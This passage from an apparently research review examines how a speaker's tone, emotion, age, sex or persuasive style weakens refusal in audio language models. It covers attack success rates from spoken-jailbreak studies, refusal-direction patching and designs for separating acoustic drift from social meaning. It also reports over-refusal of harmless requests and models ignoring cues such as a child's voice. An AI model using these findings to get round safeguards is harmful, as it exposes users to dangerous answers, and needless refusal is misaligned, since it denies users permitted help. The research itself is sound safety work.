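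The experiment also does not isolate the refusal direction, because replacing a head's whole activation changes everything the head encodes, including words and tone. Foo and Lee made a narrower change in Qwen2.5-Omni by restoring only the projection onto the refusal direction, but they had first removed that projection artificially, not by changing the voice. Qian and Li also report no patching of harmless requests. If the patched model refused those too, fewer harmful answers would be poor evidence of restored refusal. They conclude that head 11 is a candidate location and do not claim to have established a mechanism.

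### Twenty-eight layers or thirty-two

It is also somewhat unclear which network these measurements describe. Qian and Li counted 28 layers with 28 heads each, or 784 heads. But Cheng and colleagues' plot of Qwen2-Audio's activations ends at layer 31, which implies 32 layers if the count starts at zero.

The available configurations support the figure of 32. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the reference for a widely used software library, gives 32 layers and 32 heads as the defaults for Qwen2 text models. A third-party model with the Qwen2-Audio architecture, hosted on Hugging Face, has the same numbers in its configuration file. That file agrees with Cheng and colleagues' plots, though it isn't the official one for the model Qian and Li tested.

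A grid of 28 by 28 does match Qwen2.5-7B, a text model from the same developer, which has 28 layers and 28 query heads per layer according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). Qwen2.5-Omni uses a backbone of this size. Qian and Li may have analysed a different model from the one they named, or given the wrong dimensions for the right one. The third-party file also contains the number 28 in a setting for sliding-window attention, which limits how many earlier tokens a layer can use. Someone could mistake that setting for the number of layers, but this wouldn't explain the 28 heads.

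If Qian and Li searched only 28 layers and 28 heads per layer in a model with 32 of each, they missed 240 of its 1,024 heads. The patching result could still be valid, because layer 14 and head 11 exist in that model, but the search might have missed a higher-ranking head. If they used another model, the projections can't explain Qwen2-Audio's behaviour. Publishing the exact model version and analysis code would settle this without releasing any harmful recordings.

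The correct number of layers also affects how to interpret layer 14. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the refusal direction had the greatest effect at layer 17 of 28. Foo and Lee report large effects at layer 18 of 30 in Voxtral and at layer 20 of 32 in both Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio. These layers are all about 60% of the way through the backbone, which in a 32-layer Qwen2-Audio would be around layer 19 or 20.

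Layer 14 may therefore be too early. Even in Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 14 had only about a quarter of the effect of removing it at layer 17, and later layers can compensate for a change. Measuring the projection at every layer would show whether its fall under panic persists until the model produces its first word.

### Evidence from other models and other sounds

Foo and Lee repeated their comparison of layer 16 with the projector in three more synthetic voices. Removing the direction again had a large effect only at layer 16, which suggests that the refusal mechanism in Qwen2.5-Omni does not depend on one particular synthesiser. However, they did not measure whether a change of voice lowers the projection onto that direction, and they haven't tested human speech.

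Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Interference*, report that harmless audio with certain vocal qualities can move a model's activations away from refusal. They typed the harmful request, so they did not test how the way someone speaks a request affects refusal. Because their internal measurements compare inputs that include audio with text alone, some of the movement could come from adding any sound, and ordinary synthetic speech also increased the attack success rate.

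They found that when typed requests already drew harmful answers most of the time, adding the audio made harmful answers less frequent, even though the model's first word shifted further away from refusal. This bears directly on the weak-link explanation, because a weaker refusal signal evidently does not guarantee a harmful answer. The audio may have reduced harmful answers for a different reason, by disrupting the model's ability to follow the typed request.

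Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide a useful method for studying accents in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, but they did not measure refusal. They computed the average shift in activations between accented and standard speech at each encoder layer and found that accent information was concentrated in a narrow band of middle layers. Steering the activations to correct this shift reduced speech recognition errors for all eight accents tested.

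The same correction could help explain failed refusals. Researchers could apply it to harmful requests spoken in an accent that weakens refusal, then measure recognition errors and the projection onto the refusal direction in the backbone. If both recognition and refusal improved, misheard words might have caused part of the problem. If the correction restored refusals of requests the model had already recognised correctly, the accent must have affected refusal in some other way.

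*AOR-Bench* provides a behavioural comparison by measuring how often models refuse requests that sound harmful but are not. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of them in a neutral voice, 45.5% in a fearful one and 44.5% in a happy one. Gemini-2.5 refused 65.8% in a neutral voice, 67.3% in a fearful one and 68.5% in a happy one. A change of emotion can thus make one model slightly less likely to refuse and another slightly more likely.

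The decrease in Qwen3-Omni could mean that emotional speech weakened the model's general tendency to refuse, or that the requests registered as less suspicious. Counting refusals can't distinguish between these possibilities, whether the requests are harmless or harmful.

### Separating weaker refusal from weaker recognition of harm

A lower projection onto the refusal direction is ambiguous in the same way. The model may still represent a panicked request as harmful but fail to turn that representation into a refusal, as the weak-link explanation claims. Or panic may weaken the representation of harm itself, so that the refusal mechanism works normally but receives a weaker input. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to measure the model's representation of harm separately from its refusal signal, on the same recordings.

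Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared two positions in text models. Their work suggests that in speech, harm would be measured at the end of the recording and refusal at the position just before the answer.

Comparing only refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones would mix harm with refusal. A cleaner design uses four groups of neutral recordings: harmful requests that the model refuses, harmful requests that it answers, harmless requests that it refuses and harmless requests that it answers. With m for the average activation of each group, the harm direction is

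u = ½ [(m_harmful, refused − m_harmless, refused) + (m_harmful, answered − m_harmless, answered)]

Both differences compare requests with the same outcome, so refusal mostly cancels out. The refusal direction reverses the comparison:

r = ½ [(m_harmful, refused − m_harmful, answered) + (m_harmless, refused − m_harmless, answered)]

Researchers would compute u at the end of the recording and r just before the answer, then scale both to length 1. A model that refuses about half of the harmless requests in *AOR-Bench* would provide plenty of examples for the groups that are usually hardest to fill.

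The next step is to keep both directions fixed and measure the same requests in a panicked voice. For recognition of harm, the gap between harmful and harmless requests matters more than the projection of harmful requests alone:

D = average of h·u for harmful requests − average of h·u for harmless requests

Suppose that in a neutral voice the average projection is 6 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, so the difference, D, is 5. If a panicked voice changes the averages to 4 and −1, D is still 5, and the model separates the two kinds of request as well as before, provided the spread within each group hasn't grown. If it changes them to 4 and 3, D falls to 1. The average for harmful requests drops by 2 in both cases, but the model becomes worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones only in the second.

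| Effect of panic | Gap in harm, D | Projection onto r | Change that should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker recognition of harm | Shrinks | Falls for harmful requests | Restoring the neutral projection onto u |
| Weaker link between harm and refusal | Stays about the same | Falls mainly for harmful requests | Restoring the projection onto r, but not onto u |
| Lower readiness to refuse anything | Stays about the same | Falls for harmful and harmless requests alike | Restoring the projection onto r, which also brings back refusals of harmless requests |

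The interventions in the last column are necessary because a probe or a projection may detect information that the model doesn't use. A stable gap in harm would be much stronger evidence for a weak link if restoring the neutral projection onto r brought refusals back and restoring the neutral projection onto u did not. A model that compares harm with a fixed threshold could fail even when D stays at 5, if panic lowers the harm projection of every request. In that case, restoring the projection onto u should bring refusals back, which would place the fault before the refusal signal.

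## Whether models take the tone as a reason to answer

A model might refuse less often when the speaker sounds panicked, even if it detects both the panic and the harm in the request. It may have learned from human conversation that frightened people need help quickly, or that people who sound authoritative are entitled to an answer. If so, the model is responding to the social meaning of the tone, and the change in its activations is part of that response.

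If models take a distressed tone as a reason to answer, distress should lower refusals more than excitement or background noise that changes the sound just as much, especially when help seems urgent. Distress expressed in words should also lower refusals, even in a flat voice. Drift alone would not lead us to expect either effect.

### Self-harm and the crisis-responder explanation

Because requests about self-harm had the highest success rate of any subject, Qian and Li suggest that Qwen2-Audio may act like a crisis responder. Of the 15 requests about self-harm, 10 drew a harmful answer in at least one of the six deliveries, compared with 34 of the 80 requests on the other five subjects. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Chance is an even more likely explanation because self-harm stands out only for having the highest rate of the six subjects.

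The count pools all six deliveries, so it doesn't show whether panic mattered more for self-harm than for other subjects. Illegal activities came second, although a frightened voice is a less obvious reason to help with a crime.

The explanation also works only if the model responds to urgency but not to the speaker's welfare. A good crisis responder would offer support and a helpline to someone at risk of self-harm, and the judges would not have counted that as a harmful answer.

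Two other results for Qwen2-Audio count against the explanation. The model gave far fewer harmful answers to requests with added emotional phrases, read in a flat voice, than to the original requests read in a panicked voice. If it were responding to distress, expressing the distress in words should have had a larger effect, unless the added phrases also made the requests more suspicious. In the emotion experiments by Feng, Liu and colleagues, listeners agreed that the fearful recordings sounded fearful, but the model gave harmful answers to them no more often than to neutral ones.

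Qian and Li themselves leave the question open. They list empathy-like behaviour alongside unfamiliar input and changes in the model's attention as competing explanations.

### Persuasive speaking styles

*Now You Hear Me* introduces five speaking styles based on psychological studies of persuasion. In the main test, every voice spoke the same words, taken from an existing jailbreak that hides a harmful request in a fictional story. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over three collections of requests.

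| Model | Neutral | Authoritative | Assertive | Emotive | Warm | Playful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 48.1% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 53.6% | 56.3% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.3% | 89.3% | 86.5% | 87.3% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.5% | 76.6% | 75.7% | 74.4% | 76.1% | 74.6% |

Within each model, styles with very different social meanings had similar effects. If GPT-4o treated authority as permission, a commanding voice should have worked better than a playful one, but it worked slightly less well. Warmth and authority may both persuade, for different reasons, but the results would look much the same if any departure from the neutral synthetic voice weakened refusal. A bored voice would have been a useful control, because it changes the delivery without giving the model a reason to help.

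No style changed Gemini's average by more than 2.5 points. The researchers take these small differences as a sign that the model may rely too heavily on vocal emotion, but a model that ignored vocal emotion would produce the same pattern.

The success rate rose the most on Qwen2.5-Omni, but fewer refusals may explain little of the increase. Only 13.1% of the failed spoken attempts on this model ended in a real refusal. In the rest, the model stopped too early, repeated itself endlessly or did both. A speaking style could therefore raise the success rate by making the model more likely to finish its answer.

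The effect almost disappeared when the researchers used plain harmful requests. An urgent voice raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers from 1.0% to 1.6% and Gemini's from 4.3% to 5.6%. Out of 300 requests, that is two more harmful answers for GPT-4o and four more for Gemini. Tone may add to a jailbreak that already weakens refusal, but these results give little sign that tone alone can make either model comply.

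In a small check with human speakers, an authoritative reading of the story prompts succeeded on 11 of 20 requests with GPT-4o, compared with 9 for a plain reading. With Gemini, it succeeded on 14, compared with 12. The researchers also combined the styles with a second jailbreak that reworded the requests over 30 rounds, so the gains in that test can't be credited to the voice alone.

### Emotion, age and sex

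In *StyleBreak*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested changes to wording and voice separately before developing an attack that combines them. In one test, they kept the wording of 200 AdvBench requests and varied the emotion, apparent age or apparent sex of a synthetic voice. In another, GPT-4 rewrote the requests in an emotional tone. They tested Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Ultravox and MERaLiON, an open audio language model.

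With the original words, emotional voices raised the attack success rate by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Ultravox was especially sensitive, and its rate rose by a factor of 4.6 to 6.8. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the model is better at tasks involving emotion, which would fit the social explanation. But the emotions they tested included happiness and surprise as well as fear and sadness. If the range of 4.6 to 6.8 covers all of these emotions, a happy voice raised Ultravox's rate by a factor of at least 4.6, even though it doesn't suggest that the speaker is in a crisis.

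The voices also imitated reference clips from a large speech collection, so the speaker and recording conditions may have changed along with the emotion. Some of the increase could come from those changes.

In all four models, children's voices had the lowest success rate and elderly voices the highest, with an average gap of 13.3 points. Male voices also had a higher success rate than female voices in all four, by an average of 8.3 points. The same trends appeared in the share of answers without a refusal phrase, so mishearing is unlikely to explain the children's results. A model that misheard a request would usually have less reason to refuse it.

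If models were more cautious with children, they would be responding to social meaning, although this would strengthen refusal. Li and colleagues instead suggest that the models are more robust to higher-pitched voices. Pitch can't be the whole explanation, because the panicked voice in Qian and Li's study was higher than the neutral one and still drew far more harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio.

A newer test found no extra caution towards voices that sounded like children. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, studied assistants that receive a first-person video and a spoken question, as smart glasses might. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B about 290 harmful requests in five synthetic voices that varied in apparent age and sex. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 68.3% to 72.1%. When the speaker sounded like a child, the share was 0.2 percentage points higher for female voices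 and 2.8 points lower for male voices, but no two voices differed significantly.

Requests that could harm the speaker are the most revealing, because a child's voice is a good reason for the model to be more careful. The model gave unsafe answers to 80.6% of these requests in each of the two child voices, a rate no lower than for the adult voices.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-Omni, so the model alone can't explain the disagreement. But the requests were very different. Qwen2.5-Omni gave no harmful answers to AdvBench requests spoken in an ordinary voice in Li and colleagues' test, but it gave unsafe answers to most of the requests in Han and colleagues' test. An age difference that affects answers to openly harmful requests may not affect answers to everyday ones whose harm depends on the scene. The 13.3-point gap is also an average over four models and compares children with elderly speakers,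 so the gap between children and younger adults in Qwen2.5-Omni may have been much smaller.

### Recognising a cue without acting on it

If models answered harmful requests out of concern for the speaker, they would probably take the speaker's condition into account elsewhere too. Wang and colleagues tested this in *VoxSafeBench*, beginning with openly harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of them. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% in English text and 92.1% in clean speech. Speech alone therefore doesn't make these models more willing to help, although clean speech doesn't test the effect of distress.

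In the more relevant tests, the words were harmless and the risk came from the voice. A child asked how to use a power drill, an angry speaker asked how to use a freshly sharpened knife, and a speaker with slurred speech asked for driving directions. The models also received a written reminder that the right answer might depend on who was speaking and how. An answer counted as safe only if it mentioned the vocal cue and then gave a warning, declined, or suggested something safer.

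Wang and colleagues checked whether the models had missed the cue by playing the same recordings again and asking them about it directly, for example whether the voice belonged to a child or an adult. The table shows how often each model identified the cue and how often it took the cue into account in its ordinary answer.

| Model | Identified: child | Identified: anger | Identified: slurring | Taken into account: child | Taken into account: anger | Taken into account: slurring |
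|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 1.3% | 10.0% | 72.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5% | 26.7% | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87.4% | 32.0% | 90.0% | 49.3% | 20.0% | 40.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.1% | 64.3% | 92.5% | 39.5% | 16.3% | 76.1% |

Qwen3-Omni identified nine in ten of the children but almost never adapted its answer. Kimi-Audio missed nearly all of them, so it may not have had the information it needed to adapt. The recordings all seem to have contained the cue, so a model that usually answered "child" would score well on identification even if it couldn't tell a child's voice from an adult's.

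A model might also detect the cue but not adjust its answer appropriately. Wang and colleagues tested this by stating the cue in writing. For a child's voice, Gemini-3-Pro's rate of safe answers rose from 39.5% to 85.0%, so it could usually answer safely when told the speaker was a child but often failed to when it had only the voice. For anger, the rate rose only from 16.3% to 32.0%, so the model usually gave an ordinary answer even when told the speaker was angry.

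The use of synthetic voices does not explain the models' weak response to emotion. When three adults recorded some of the same scripts, models answered their angry speech safely 8.5% of the time on average, compared with 5.5% for synthetic angry speech. The adults did not re-record the tests of children's voices or slurred speech.

These results make it less plausible that models generally adjust their answers to the speaker's state. Some models may fail to do so partly because their middle layers suppress information about how the words are spoken. But the results don't rule out a narrower effect. If a speaker's agitation made a model more likely to help, the model would answer the question about the knife, and the test would count that answer as a failure. Tone could also influence an answer that never mentions it.

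Another part of *VoxSafeBench* shows that voices can affect a model's judgements of people. Two speakers read the same description of their qualifications, one calmly and one emotionally, and the model had to say which was more competent. Wang and colleagues took the share of answers that followed the stereotype by choosing the calm speaker and subtracted the share that chose the emotional one, counting neutral answers in the total. Gemini-3-Pro favoured the calm speaker by 35.8 points when the question was in English, but favoured the emotional speaker by 41.4 points when the same recordings came with a question in Chinese.

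A fixed acoustic disturbance would not easily explain why the same recordings produced opposite preferences. Gemini-3-Pro's judgement of a speaker seems to depend on emotion in the voice, at least when the model is asked for a comparison. This does not show whether such judgements also affect its refusals.

### Emotion and refusals of harmless requests

If distress makes a model more willing to help, it should also reduce refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. *AOR-Bench* could be used to test this, because its spoken requests sound harmful until the background reveals an innocent setting, such as a kitchen or a game.

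A fearful tone lowered refusals slightly less than a happy one did in Qwen3-Omni, and did not lower them at all in Gemini-2.5. Faster speech, which might suggest urgency, had opposite effects in two models. Neither pattern fits the idea that models generally treat distress as a reason to answer.

The effect of apparent sex also differed from that in *StyleBreak*, where Li and colleagues found that models gave more harmful answers to male voices. In *AOR-Bench*, two models refused harmless requests more often in a male voice than in a female one. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% versus 41.8%, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 48.1% versus 41.7%. *StyleBreak* did not include either model, so the results may reflect quirks of individual models rather than a shared tendency to treat male and female voices differently.

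*AOR-Bench* warns that current models may not perceive such fine vocal cues well, which could hide a social effect. It also found that the models made too little use of the background. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average rate of needless refusals in every model. *VoxSafeBench* found a similar gap between written and audible cues.

Audio edits with no social meaning can also weaken refusal. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of SALMONN-7B, adding machine noise had this effect, as did making the first second of the audio louder.

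### How to separate social meaning from drift

Panic and a random acoustic edit usually differ in how much they change the speech encoder's output as well as in meaning, so comparing them directly cannot separate the two effects. Researchers could instead take an edit with no social meaning, such as a filter that muffles the voice, and adjust it until it shifts the encoder's output as far as panic does. They would check with listeners that the edited voice does not sound distressed, and use a transcription test to check that the model can still recognise the words.

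If R is the attack success rate, the total effect of panic can then be split into two parts:

R(panicked) − R(neutral) = [R(matched edit) − R(neutral)] + [R(panicked) − R(matched edit)]

The first part is the effect of the acoustic change, and the second is what panic adds beyond it, possibly its social meaning. If the rates were 5% for neutral speech, 30% for the matched edit and 40% for panic, the acoustic change would account for 25 of the 35 points, and the remaining 10 would need another explanation.

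An edit that shifts the activations as far as panic does may shift them in a different direction, so a single edit could give a misleading answer. Panic's direction might matter more for refusal. Researchers would therefore need several kinds of matched edit, as well as a delivery such as joyful excitement, which can be as fast and high-pitched as panic but doesn't suggest that anyone needs help. They should match the recordings at the encoder, not by their projection onto the refusal direction. If the social meaning of panic works by lowering that projection, matching on it would remove the effect they were trying to measure.

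A second test would keep the neutral recording and add a written note that the speaker sounds panicked, which supplies the social meaning without changing the sound. In *VoxSafeBench*, Gemini-3-Pro and a version of Qwen3-Omni acted on written cues more often than on audible ones, so if the note had no effect, that would be strong evidence against the social explanation for those models. A higher success rate would be weaker evidence for it, because a model may respond to a written statement about panic but not to the sound of it.

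Both tests should include requests where panic makes help seem urgent and requests where it doesn't. If models respond to a crisis, panic should have a larger effect on the first group, while the matched edits should affect both groups about equally. Neither Qian and Li nor *Now You Hear Me* nor *StyleBreak* reports matching deliveries in this way, though another team may have done so.
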